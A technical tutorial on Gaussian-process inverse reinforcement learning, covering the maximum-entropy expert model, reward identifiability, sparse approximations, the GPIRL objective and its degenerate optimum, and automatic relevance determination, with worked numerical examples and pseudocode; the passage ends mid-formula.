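# Gaussian-process inverse reinforcement learning: learning nonlinear reward functions from demonstrations

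## What does it mean to model a reward function as a Gaussian process?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for situations, from the behaviour of someone who already performs a task well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. People often find it harder to write down the reward for a task than to perform the task. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where it is difficult to state exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another. Arenz, in *Inverse Optimal Control*, gives the example of a chess player, who considers many features of a position but could not list them all or give their exact weights.

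Until 2011 most IRL methods treated the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, which are numbers that describe a state, such as the distance to the nearest police car. Two papers that year replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that leaves the shape of the reward largely open. *Inverse reinforcement learning with Gaussian process* (Qiao and Beling, 2011) argues that a weighted sum may be an unreasonable assumption for many practical problems. It gives each action its own Gaussian-process reward and learns it from the expert's preferences among actions. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses one Gaussian process over the state features and combines it with a model of an expert who makes mistakes, which earlier nonlinear methods had lacked. Both papers call their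 algorithm GPIRL. Later teaching material, such as Arenz's introduction and Oh's lecture slides, *Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keeps that name for the algorithm of Levine and colleagues, and Qiao and Beling's is easier to recognise as the preference-graph method.

### Decision problems with the reward missing

The task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r. Levine and colleagues let the reward depend on the state alone. On a simulated highway, a state might record the car's lane and speed and the positions of the other vehicles. An action changes the lane or the speed.

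A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy maximises the expected value of r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + … over the states that follow. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. V(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that first takes action a. An optimal agent picks the action with the largest Q.

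In IRL the algorithm receives everything in the MDP except r. It also receives demonstrations, which are paths of states and actions that the expert produced, and the features of each state. It has to find a reward under which those paths make sense, and the trouble is that a great many rewards qualify. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the complete set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As Qiao and Beling restate the condition, it requires for every action a that

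(Pₑ − Pₐ)(I − γPₑ)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

Here r is the vector of rewards, one per state, Pₑ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and Pₐ is the matrix when the agent takes action a in every state. The product (I − γPₑ)⁻¹ r gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The inequality therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after the expert's action as after any other action.

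A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequality because every action is then equally good. So does any other constant reward, which *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes as "background" reward that the agent collects whatever it does. Multiplying r by any positive number also preserves the inequality, and the sum of two solutions is another solution. To choose among solutions, Ng and Russell picked the reward that gives the widest gap between the expert's actions and the alternatives. This rules out constant rewards, but the preference for a wide gap comes from the analyst, not from the expert's behavior.

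### A noisy expert

Human demonstrations are rarely optimal, and a method that insists on optimality must twist the reward until every slip looks deliberate. Levine and colleagues instead used the maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) model, which Ziebart and colleagues had introduced to IRL in 2008. In this model the expert takes better actions more often, without always taking the best one:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

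V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions a

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The opening equation, Q = r + γTV in matrix form, is the ordinary Bellman equation, except that in V the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that this "soft" maximum exceeds the true one by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Kang also proves that repeatedly substituting V into Q and back converges to the same answer from any starting guess. Each candidate reward therefore implies exactly one policy, which a computer can find by iteration.

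Suppose a driver can choose between two actions. If their Q values differ by 0.2, the model gives the better action a probability of about 55%, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Choices are close to random when the difference is small and become nearly deterministic as it grows.

Kang derives these equations in two ways. The first assumes that the agent earns a bonus for varied choices, measured by the entropy of its policy. The second, from econometrics, assumes that the agent always picks the best action, but that the value of each action includes a random shock only the agent sees. With the shocks scaled suitably, the two accounts predict identical behaviour, so an observer cannot distinguish them from records of states and actions. Behaviour that the MaxEnt model treats as noise may therefore reflect either error or a consideration missing from the observer's description of the state.

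The probability of the demonstrations D under a reward r follows directly. Leaving out the transition probabilities, which do not depend on the reward, the log-likelihood is a sum over every step of every path:

log P(D | r) = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

Each term is the log-probability of one observed action, so it is never positive, and it approaches zero when the reward makes that action almost certain. The zero reward now scores badly because it gives all actions the same Q and so predicts random choice. With five actions, each term is then −log 5, or about −1.6. Any reward that makes the expert's actions more probable than chance scores better. The model also determines the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward would predict a more consistent expert.

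How much ambiguity remains? Levine and colleagues write that a complete stochastic policy determines the reward uniquely, which is too strong as a general statement. Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for any value function one cares to write down, some reward has that value function and produces exactly the observed policy. Kang derives the whole family of equivalent rewards. Take any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r(s, a) with

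r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a].

This raises Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s. The action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences in Q between actions in the same state.

That family includes rewards that depend on the action. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state, as GPIRL does, rules out most of the family. Kang states that the policy then determines the reward up to an added constant exactly when no Φ other than a constant gives a correction that is the same for all actions. Whether this holds depends on the transitions. A knight on a chessboard always moves to a square of the opposite colour, so it receives a bonus placed on all the dark squares every second move whatever it does, and its moves can never reveal the bonus. If the knight could also stand still, its behaviour would reveal the bonus.

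All of this assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, but an actual data set contains only a few paths through a few states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, even with unlimited data, behaviour leaves the reward undetermined on events that the expert never produces. The likelihood therefore narrows the set of possible rewards, but choosing among those that remain requires a further assumption.

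### A number for every state, or a weight for every feature

The least restrictive choice is to give every state its own reward and adjust these rewards freely to maximize the log-likelihood. Levine and colleagues point out that nothing prevents this. The resulting table of rewards may fit the demonstrations very well, but it has no entries for new states, such as those on a different stretch of highway with other cars in other places. Even on the original highway, the reward for one state doesn't restrict the reward for a nearly identical state, so the reward might rise exactly along the demonstrated path and be meaningless a car-length to the side.

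If the reward is a function of features, it carries over to new states, because anyone who can measure a new state's features can compute its reward. Abbeel and Ng assumed the linear form r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …, in which only the weights are unknown. This form is easy to read, and a handful of weights can be learned from little data, but it severely restricts the reward, as the highway example shows.

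In one of Levine and colleagues' experiments the driver goes as fast as possible, except that within two car-lengths of a police vehicle it avoids more than double the speed of traffic. Reduce this to two speeds and two situations, with rewards chosen for illustration:

| | Moderate speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| No police nearby | 0 | +1 |
| Police within two car-lengths | 0 | −1 |

Let one feature be 1 at high speed and 0 otherwise, and the other be 1 near police and 0 otherwise. A linear reward adds the same amount for high speed whether or not police are near. In the table, however, high speed is worth +1 on the open road and −1 beside a police car. No pair of weights can produce both values, even with a constant added. If the weight on speed is positive, the learned reward favours speeding past the police, and if it is negative, the learned reward favours driving slowly on an empty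 road. The sign depends on how the demonstrations divide between the two situations. More demonstrations of the same driver do not help, because a linear function of these features cannot represent the driver's reward.

An engineer can fix this problem by adding a feature that equals 1 only when the car is both fast and near police. The reward is then linear in the features again, and Levine and colleagues concede that when such features are already known, linear MaxEnt should do about as well as their own method. But the engineer has to know which combination matters before learning what the driver cares about. Twenty basic features form 190 pairs, and the engineer must also choose thresholds such as "two car-lengths". Several earlier algorithms constructed such combinations automatically, but they assumed the expert was optimal, so a human driver's ordinary mistake could count as evidence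 for a spurious rule.

### A probability distribution over rewards

A Gaussian process still treats reward as a function of features, but it doesn't assume a particular formula for that function. If the reward of a single state is unknown, a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution can represent the uncertainty with a mean and a variance. For two states, a joint Gaussian has two means, two variances and a covariance, which measures how much the rewards tend to vary together. If the states are almost alike, the covariance should be high, so that learning about one reward also improves the estimate of the other.

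A Gaussian process is a family of random variables, often infinitely many, in which every finite subset follows a joint Gaussian. Broderick (2026) takes this standard definition from Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). Here, each variable is the reward at one point x in feature space. There is a variable for every point, so a single draw of all of them is an entire reward function.

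The prior mean m(x) and the kernel k(x, x′) specify the process. The mean is the expected reward at x before any data arrive, and the kernel is the covariance between the rewards at x and x′. Analysts usually set the mean to zero. Arenz explains that in ordinary regression they can subtract the average of the data first. IRL has no average to subtract, but the choice matters little because adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged.

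The kernel carries the substantive assumption. GPIRL starts from the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Λ (x − x′)),

where β is the overall variance and Λ is a diagonal matrix with one weight for each feature; learning these weights is how the method finds out which features matter. With a single feature, and with β and the weight both equal to 1, the covariance is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at distance one, 0.14 at distance two and 0.01 at distance three. States with similar features therefore get similar rewards, and states far apart in feature space vary almost independently. This kernel favours rewards that change smoothly with the features, which is a weaker assumption than linearity but an assumption all the same. A penalty that switches on at exactly two car-lengths strains it.

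Suppose now that the rewards at n points are known. Write u for the list of known values, K for the n × n matrix of covariances among those points, and c for the list of covariances between them and a new point z. Because all n + 1 rewards are jointly Gaussian, the standard rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian on another gives the distribution of the reward at z:

mean = cᵀK⁻¹u

variance = k(z, z) − cᵀK⁻¹c

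The mean is a weighted sum of the known rewards, with weights that depend on the positions of z and the known points relative to one another. The variance is the prior variance k(z, z) minus an amount that reflects how informative the known points are about the reward at z. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the rewards are known but not on their values u.

If the only known reward is −1 and the kernel is the same as before, the predicted mean at the known point is −1 and the variance is zero. One unit away, the mean is −0.61 and the variance is 0.63. Three units away, the mean is almost zero and the variance is almost 1, as in the prior.

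A Gaussian process can fit the police example without a separate feature for speeding near police. Suppose the four cells of the table are points in a two-dimensional feature space, with axes for speed and closeness to police, and their rewards are known. The points are distinct, so K has an inverse, and the mean function passes through all four values, including the reversal that the weighted sum could not represent. For a car at high speed, midway on the police axis between the +1 and the −1, the predicted reward is zero.

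### Rewards that nobody observes

The worked examples assumed that some rewards were known. Ordinary Gaussian-process regression similarly starts from pairs of inputs and observed outputs, where each output is usually the true function value plus noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², we add σ² to the diagonal of K and use the same two formulas. The posterior is still Gaussian and can be computed exactly with linear algebra.

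Demonstrations don't include reward values, not even noisy ones. When a driver slows down behind a police car, we observe only the state and the action. The action is evidence about the difference between the Q values of slowing down and keeping speed. Each Q value combines the rewards of many states that the car might reach later, through transition probabilities, discounting and the soft maximum. So one observed action is weak evidence about the rewards of many states, including those the driver chose to avoid.

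The list u in the formulas is therefore unknown, and the likelihood that connects it to the data is not Gaussian. GPIRL estimates the values in u together with the kernel's adjustable numbers. The Gaussian-process prior alone cannot determine u, because its mean is zero. For any fixed kernel, the most probable reward before any data is therefore zero everywhere, the same degenerate answer that satisfied Ng and Russell's inequalities. The MaxEnt likelihood moves the estimate away from zero because, under a reward of zero, the expert would act at random.

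## How is the Gaussian process fitted when only actions are observed?

GPIRL searches for the rewards u and the kernel that together best explain the expert's actions. An optimiser starts from a guess and adjusts it to raise a score that combines the MaxEnt likelihood of the demonstrations with the Gaussian-process prior.

### Rewards at a few chosen points

The points whose rewards make up u have the name inducing points. Each one is a position in feature space, such as "middle lane, top speed, police car three lengths ahead". Write Xᵤ for the list of all n positions. Levine and colleagues put an inducing point at the features of every state on the demonstrated paths and add some random states. The positions then stay fixed. (How many points a problem needs, and what they cost, is a matter of scale that comes later.)

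The unknowns are u and the hyperparameters θ, which are the kernel's adjustable numbers: the variance β and the feature weights on the diagonal of Λ. A problem with 100 inducing points and 20 features has 121 unknowns. By Bayes' rule, their probability given the demonstrations D is proportional to

P(D, u, θ | Xᵤ) = [ ∫ P(D | r) P(r | u, θ, Xᵤ) dr ] × P(u, θ | Xᵤ).

The rightmost factor is the prior probability of the unknowns. Inside the integral, P(D | r) is the MaxEnt likelihood, and P(r | u, θ, Xᵤ) is the Gaussian distribution of the rewards at all states given u, with the conditional mean and variance from the previous section. The integral averages the likelihood over every reward function that equals u at the inducing points.

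Because the MaxEnt likelihood is not Gaussian in r, the integral has no closed form, unlike its counterpart in ordinary regression.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) presents the GPIRL objective slightly differently, as an integral over the whole latent reward, maximised over θ alone. Levine and colleagues maximise over u as well, and integrate only over the uncertainty in the reward that remains once u is given. This difference causes most of the problems described later.

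### Setting the leftover variance to zero

Levine and colleagues remove the integral by assuming that u leaves nothing open. They keep the conditional mean of r and set its variance to zero. The literature on sparse Gaussian processes calls this the deterministic training conditional, the "training conditional" being the distribution of the function at the training inputs given its values at the inducing points. Stack the covariance lists cᵀ of the previous section, one row for each state, into a matrix C. The rewards at all states are then

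r = C K⁻¹ u,

where K is still the matrix of covariances among the inducing points. Each guess at u and θ now gives exactly one reward function, and the likelihood needs evaluating only there.

If every state is an inducing point, the step loses no accuracy, because r equals u and the conditional variance is already zero. Otherwise, it discards the conditional variance. In the earlier example with a single known reward, it keeps the mean of −0.61 one unit away but drops the variance of 0.63.

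Levine and colleagues defend using the mean because anyone predicting a new state's reward with the model would also report the mean. That is a fair reason to use it for prediction, but it does not make the mean a substitute for the integral, because the likelihood is not linear in r. Suppose the rewards of two options have means that differ by 2, and each reward has an independent leftover variance of 1. The model gives the better option a probability of 88% at the means, but about 82% when averaged over the leftover variance. Dropping the variance therefore makes the model's expert look more consistent than the full calculation would.

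Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, compare such approximations by working out the prior that each one implies. Under the deterministic conditional, the rewards are C K⁻¹ u, and since u has covariance K, their covariance is C K⁻¹ Cᵀ. If a state is far from every inducing point, its row of C is nearly zero, and so is the variance of its reward. The original Gaussian process assigns the most uncertainty to such a state's reward, whereas the approximation fixes it almost exactly at zero. During fitting, the algorithm therefore can't explain an expert's detour by a low reward in a region of feature space without inducing points, and has to adjust rewards elsewhere.

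Dilkas (2019), in *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, retains the full conditional variance of r and fits a Gaussian distribution over u instead of a single value. The integral then stays in the objective, and Dilkas had to prove that the derivative can be taken inside it. Most successors to GPIRL use approximations that take less computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) replaces an intractable integral with the posterior mean, and Jin and colleagues set the variance to zero in the layer of their model that produces the reward.

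### A score with two terms

With the integral gone, the logarithm of the joint probability is a sum:

L = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log |K| − (n/2) log 2π + log P(θ).

The sum of the Q − V terms is the log-likelihood of the observed actions at r = C K⁻¹ u. The remaining terms come from the Gaussian process. All the terms are log-probabilities, so the formula fixes their relative weight, and the analyst does not set the strength of the prior separately. The likelihood has one term per observed action, so its influence grows as demonstrations are added.

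The expression −½ uᵀK⁻¹u measures how well the rewards u fit the kernel. Take two inducing points with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 give a value of −0.13, while rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 give −2.5, because points this similar should have similar rewards. Scaling up either pair of rewards lowers the value further, which discourages large rewards.

The determinant |K| measures how freely the kernel lets the rewards vary. It is 1 for two uncorrelated points and 0.19 for two points with correlation 0.9. A flexible kernel spreads its probability over many reward functions, so each has a lower density, and the term −½ log |K| accounts for this. On their poster, Levine and colleagues label this term "penalizes complexity" and the other "penalizes poor fit". A kernel that lets the reward at every state vary freely fits well but has a large complexity penalty. If one kernel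 weight is enough to account for u, raising another increases the determinant without improving the fit.

The last part, log P(θ), is a prior on the hyperparameters. In regression one can often leave it out. GPIRL fails without it.

Since the score is a sum, later work could replace one part and keep the rest. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) kept the Gaussian-process term and its prior and changed only the likelihood, to suit continuous control. Oh describes a 2016 variant that changes the kernel so that the same objective can include negatively weighted demonstrations of what not to do.

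### Nine choices out of ten

A small example shows how the terms interact. An expert chooses between two options ten times, taking A nine times and B once. Each choice ends the task, so the Q values are the two rewards.

Let g be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The model gives A the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and the log-likelihood of the ten choices is

9g − 10 log(1 + eᵍ).

Without a prior, the best g makes the predicted frequency of A equal to the observed 90%. That requires g = ln 9, or about 2.20.

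Now make A and B inducing points, with prior variance 1 and correlation ρ. The gap then has a prior variance of 2 − 2ρ. The MAP estimate, meaning the single most probable value under the posterior, satisfies

9 − 10 P(A) = g / (2 − 2ρ).

The left side is the number of times the expert took A minus the number the model expects. The right side is how strongly the prior pulls the gap towards zero.

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
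|---|---|---|
| MAP gap | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Predicted probability of A | 82% | 63% |
| Log-likelihood of the ten choices | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Fit of u to the kernel | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Log-determinant term | 0 | +0.8 |
| Total, without constants and log P(θ) | −4.1 | −5.0 |

Under the correlated kernel, the gap of 2.20 that best fits the data is almost five standard deviations from zero, so the estimate is only 0.54 and the resulting reward predicts the expert poorly. Under the uncorrelated kernel, the same gap is about one and a half standard deviations from zero, and the estimate can get most of the way to 2.20. The correlated kernel scores 0.8 higher for simplicity but 1.7 lower on the likelihood, so the kernel that separates A from B has the better overall score.

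If the expert had taken each option five times, the best gap would be zero under both kernels and the likelihoods would be equal. The log-determinant would then favour the correlated kernel. The algorithm has no direct information about whether A and B differ in a way that matters to the expert. Its evidence is whether the observed actions justify the larger log-determinant penalty for treating A and B as different.

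### From actions to a gradient

A real problem has too many unknowns for trial and error, so the optimiser needs the derivative of the score with respect to each one. The likelihood is the hard part to differentiate because changing one state's reward alters the values of many other states. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the derivation, which has a simple interpretation.

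Differentiate V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) with respect to the reward of some state j. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by exp(Q − V), and those weights are the model's own action probabilities:

∂V(s)/∂r(j) = Σ P(a | s) ∂Q(s, a)/∂r(j), summing over actions a.

Differentiating Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) with respect to r(j) gives 1 if s is the state j and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the expected derivative of V at the next state. If we repeatedly substitute this equation and the one for the derivative of V into each other, each pass moves one step further into the future, where a visit to j adds 1 discounted by another factor of γ. The derivative of V(s) is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to j, written N(j | s), by an agent that starts in s and follows the soft policy. The derivative of Q(s, a) is the same count for an agent that first takes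 action a, written N(j | s, a).

Each observed action contributes Q(s, a) − V(s) to the log-likelihood, so the derivative of the whole is

h(j) = Σ [N(j | s, a) − N(j | s)], summing over observed steps.

When a driver brakes behind a police car, the algorithm compares the states that tend to follow braking with those that tend to follow the current model's choice in the same state. It raises the reward of states that braking makes more likely and lowers the reward of those it makes less likely. The present state appears once in each count and cancels, so an action gives no evidence about the reward of the state in which the expert takes it, except through the chance of returning there. In the ten choices with all rewards at zero, the model predicts five of each option, so h is +4 for A and −4 for B.

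The entries of h always add up to zero, because both counts total 1/(1 − γ) over all states. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore does not change the likelihood, which is consistent with the earlier point that behaviour does not reveal such a constant, so only the prior determines the overall level of the rewards.

Gleave and Toyer use a slightly different likelihood in which the step at time t has weight γᵗ. The intermediate terms then cancel along a path, which leaves, given enough demonstrations, the discounted visits in the data minus the visits the policy would make from the start. GPIRL weights all steps equally, so the cancellation is incomplete when γ is below 1. Gleave and Toyer also note that the original justification of the MaxEnt model, as the least committed policy that matches the expert's average features, holds only for rewards linear in those features. For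 a Gaussian-process reward, the justification is instead maximum likelihood and the model's record in practice.

The chain rule carries h from the states back to the inducing points. Since r = C K⁻¹ u, the derivative of the score with respect to u is

∂L/∂u = K⁻¹ (Cᵀh − u).

Setting this to zero gives u = Cᵀh. At the optimum for a fixed kernel, the reward at an inducing point is therefore the sum, over all states, of the remaining mismatch times the state's covariance with that point. The mismatches can all be zero only if the reward is zero everywhere. In the table's uncorrelated case, the expected number of A choices under the model is 8.23 and the observed number is 9, so h is 0.77 for A and −0.77 for B. The two rewards have these same values, so the gap between them is 1.54.

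For a hyperparameter, write ∂K and ∂C for the derivatives of the two matrices with respect to it. Then

∂L/∂θ = hᵀ(∂C − C K⁻¹ ∂K) K⁻¹u + ½ uᵀK⁻¹ ∂K K⁻¹u − ½ tr(K⁻¹ ∂K) + ∂ log P(θ),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The part with h arises because changing a feature weight changes how the model interpolates between inducing points, even if u stays put. It vanishes for the variance β, which multiplies both C and K and cancels from C K⁻¹. It also vanishes for every hyperparameter when all states are inducing points, because nothing is left to interpolate. The actions then influence the kernel only indirectly, by way of the rewards in u.

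### A score that rises without limit

If the correlation in the example with ten choices is raised from 0.9 to 0.999, the MAP gap falls to 0.008 and the model predicts A 50.2% of the time, so it has learned almost nothing about the expert. Its log-likelihood is −6.9, about the same as for coin flips. But the determinant of K is only 0.002, which raises the log-determinant term to +3.1. The total is −3.8, higher than the −4.1 of the uncorrelated kernel, and it keeps rising to infinity as the correlation approaches 1.

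Levine and colleagues identified this failure and two ways it can occur. As the feature weights in Λ go to zero, all points become indistinguishable and K approaches a singular matrix. As β goes to zero, K goes to zero. In both cases −½ log |K| goes to infinity, while every other part of the score stays finite if u shrinks along with the kernel.

Sixteen demonstrations of eight steps, with five possible actions at each step, contain 128 actions. Predicting all of them at random lowers the log-likelihood by at most 128 × log 5, or 206. With 100 inducing points, dividing β by 100 and u by 10 leaves the fit term unchanged and adds 230 to the log-determinant term, which more than offsets that loss. An optimiser that only follows the score would therefore stop fitting the demonstrations.

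Ordinary regression does not have this problem because its outputs are fixed data. If the kernel shrinks while the outputs stay non-zero, the fit term falls without limit, which stops the collapse. Observation noise also keeps the matrix away from singularity. In GPIRL the outputs are unknown, so they can shrink with the kernel.

The collapse comes from maximising over u. Averaging over u instead, as in Jin and colleagues' description of the objective, gives the probability of the demonstrations under the kernel, which cannot exceed 1. For the ten choices, this average is about 0.0087 with the uncorrelated kernel and 0.0024 with a correlation of 0.9. As the correlation approaches 1, it falls to 1/1,024, the probability of any particular sequence of ten coin flips. The averaged score has no degenerate optimum, and it is 3.7 times as high for the uncorrelated kernel, which separates A from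 B, as for the kernel with a correlation of 0.9. In a full-sized problem, however, computing the average requires the intractable integral that GPIRL was designed to avoid, so Levine and colleagues fixed the maximised score instead.

Their repair begins with the kernel. Regression practice would add noise to the diagonal of K, but u contains the true rewards and has no noise to represent. Levine and colleagues instead suppose that the positions of the inducing points are uncertain, with independent noise of variance σ² on every feature. The expected squared distance between two points on a feature then grows by 2σ². With this put into the kernel, two different inducing points have covariance

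k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Λ (x − x′) − σ² tr(Λ)),

while the variance of each point remains β. Levine and colleagues fixed 2σ² at 0.01 and found that learning it made no significant difference. Two points that agree on every relevant feature would have had a correlation of exactly 1. If the weights sum to 1, they now have 0.995, and the algorithm can invert K.

The noise term shrinks with the weights, however, so it cannot stop them all from going to zero, and it has no effect on a collapse of β. For this the hyperparameter prior is needed:

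log P(θ) = −½ tr(K⁻²) − Σ log(Λᵢᵢ + 1), summing over features.

The trace equals the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹. Levine and colleagues call these entries partial correlations, meaning the dependence between two points once all the others are known, though the term usually refers to the entries rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The entries of K⁻¹ become infinite when the value at one point determines the value at another, so the penalty amounts to a belief that no inducing point is redundant. The penalty also grows much faster than the log-determinant term, which rewards collapse. If β falls by a factor of ten, the trace grows a hundredfold, while the log-determinant term gains only 1.15 per inducing point.

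The sum of log(Λᵢᵢ + 1) pushes the weights of unneeded features towards zero. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09, so the penalty discourages increases in small weights much more than in large ones. Levine and colleagues write that a variety of penalties would work, but that this one gave the best results.

Besides preventing a pathology, these priors favor a particular reward scale. For uncorrelated inducing points with zero reward, the trace penalty and the log-determinant together make β = √2 optimal. The priors also depend on the positions of the inducing points, most of which come from the expert's own paths. Levine and colleagues consider this legitimate because the positions are settings of the algorithm, fixed before the fit.

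In the ten-choice example, the penalties mostly determine the feature weight. A and B are one unit apart on a single feature, and β is held at 1. The full score then peaks at a weight of about 3 when the expert picks A nine times, and at about 2.5 when the expert picks each option five times or when there are no data. The choices move the weight in the right direction, but not far. A kernel learned from very few demonstrations may therefore reflect the prior as much as the expert's preferences.

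### The search and its local optima

The whole procedure fits in a short loop.

```
given: transitions T, discount γ, features of all states, demonstrations D
choose the inducing positions Xu and keep them fixed

for each restart:
    pick starting values for u, β and Λ
    repeat until the score L stops improving:
        K ← regularised kernel among the inducing points
        C ← kernel between all states and the inducing points
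        r ← C K⁻¹ u
        iterate Q = r + γ T V and V = log Σ exp Q to convergence
        policy ← exp(Q − V)
        h ← visits after each observed action
            minus visits expected from its state under the policy
        L ← Σ (Q − V) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K|
              − ½ tr(K⁻²) − Σ log(Λii + 1)
        compute the gradients of L for u, β and Λ
        update u, β and Λ with L-BFGS
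    keep this solution if its L is the highest so far

return u, β and Λ; the reward at any point x is cᵀK⁻¹u
```

L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of the score from the last few gradients. This lets it take better steps than plain gradient ascent without storing a full matrix of second derivatives. Arenz stresses that each evaluation of the score requires solving the soft Bellman equations again, because the policy changes whenever the reward does. Solving one linear system then gives all the visit counts for h. Levine and colleagues published the exact derivatives and their restart scheme in a supplement, along with MATLAB code.

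An optimiser of this kind stops at a local maximum, and the score generally has several once the kernel is free to change. In the example with ten choices, without the hyperparameter prior, the score falls from −4.1 at zero correlation to −5.0 at 0.9 and then rises again, so a search that starts at 0.8 moves towards zero and one that starts at 0.99 moves towards one. The prior prevents the climb towards one, but it does not make the score concave. Either of two correlated features may explain the same driving. If the search gives one of them a high weight early on, the rewards in u adapt to it, and switching to the other would require passing through worse scores.

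The remedy is to run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. Levine and colleagues needed only a few restarts, mainly for a more elaborate kernel that bends the feature axes with S-shaped curves. When such a curve becomes very steep, the gradient with respect to its position drops to nearly zero, so the optimiser stops moving it even if it is in the wrong place. Levine and colleagues expected that even more complex kernels might need a more robust optimiser. Restarts make a poor solution less likely, but they don't guarantee finding the global optimum.

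## How does the kernel decide which features matter?

The weights in the kernel set how far apart two states must be, feature by feature, before their rewards can differ much. GPIRL's kernel is

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β exp(−½ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ Λ (xᵢ − xⱼ)).

The diagonal matrix Λ holds one weight per feature, so the kernel is the prior variance β multiplied by a factor exp(−½ Λₖₖ dₖ²) for each feature k, where dₖ is the difference between the two states in that feature. If a feature's weight is zero, its factor is 1 however much the states differ, so the feature has no influence on the reward.

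Statisticians call this method automatic relevance determination (ARD). Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, traces it to David MacKay, who devised it for neural networks and used it to win a 1993 energy-forecasting competition. Regression papers usually report the length-scale 1/√Λₖₖ instead of the weight, and a larger weight means a shorter length-scale.

In this example, β = 1 and the two features are the distance to the nearest police car, with a weight of 1, and the distance to the nearest motorcycle, with a weight of 0.01. The last column below gives the prior standard deviation of the difference between the two rewards, which is √(2 − 2ρ) when their correlation is ρ.

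| How the two states differ | Correlation of their rewards | Typical difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| By 2 in police distance | 0.135 | 1.32 |
| By 2 in motorcycle distance | 0.980 | 0.20 |
| By 2 in both | 0.133 | 1.32 |
| By 20 in motorcycle distance | 0.135 | 1.32 |

Suppose the fit puts a reward of −1 on a state close behind a police car, and that this is the only known reward. The prediction for a state with the motorcycle two units further away is −0.98, so the two rewards are expected to be nearly equal. With the police car two units further away instead, the prediction is −0.135, and other evidence can more easily change the reward there. A difference in one highly weighted feature is enough to let two states have very different rewards, even if the states match on every other feature.

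The bottom row shows why even a small weight must be judged against the range of its feature. A weight of 0.01 makes motorcycles nearly irrelevant over two car-lengths but not over twenty, and the highways in Levine and colleagues' experiments were 64 car-lengths long.

### One scale for every feature

A simpler kernel has a single weight λ for all features. Suppose two states have the same police distance but differ by 1 in each of ten distractors, features that the expert ignores. With λ = 1, their correlation is 0.007, so the model treats them as nearly unrelated although their true rewards are equal. Lowering λ to 0.01 raises the correlation to 0.951, but then two states that differ only in police distance, by 2, have a correlation of 0.980, which is too high to separate near from far. With separate weights of 1 for police distance and 0.01 for each distractor, the first pair has a correlation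 of 0.951 and the second 0.135, so police distance affects the correlation much more than the distractors do.

If all features share one scale, each irrelevant feature increases the number of demonstrations needed, because the expert would have to show the same preference again for each combination of irrelevant values. Levine and colleagues report that GPIRL kept its accuracy in their grid worlds with twelve object colours, where only 2 of the 24 continuous features affect the reward.

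Separate weights do not fully remove the difficulty. Cai fitted an ARD model to 150 observations of a function with three relevant inputs of decreasing strength, then repeated the fit while adding irrelevant inputs, up to a total of 40 inputs. The weights of the two strongest inputs stayed clearly above those of the irrelevant ones, but the weight of the weakest fell gradually until there was almost no gap.

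### How behaviour raises a weight

In ordinary regression, the log-determinant penalty drives the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Cai gives an example with 120 observations of a function that depends on only one of two inputs. The fitted length-scales were about 1.7 and 140, which correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.00005.

GPIRL has to learn its weights from actions. In the two-by-two police example, the effect of high speed falls from +1 to −1 when police are near, a change of −2. Under the ARD kernel, with speed and closeness to police coded as 0 or 1, this change has a prior mean of zero and a variance of

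4β(1 − ρₛ)(1 − ρₚ),

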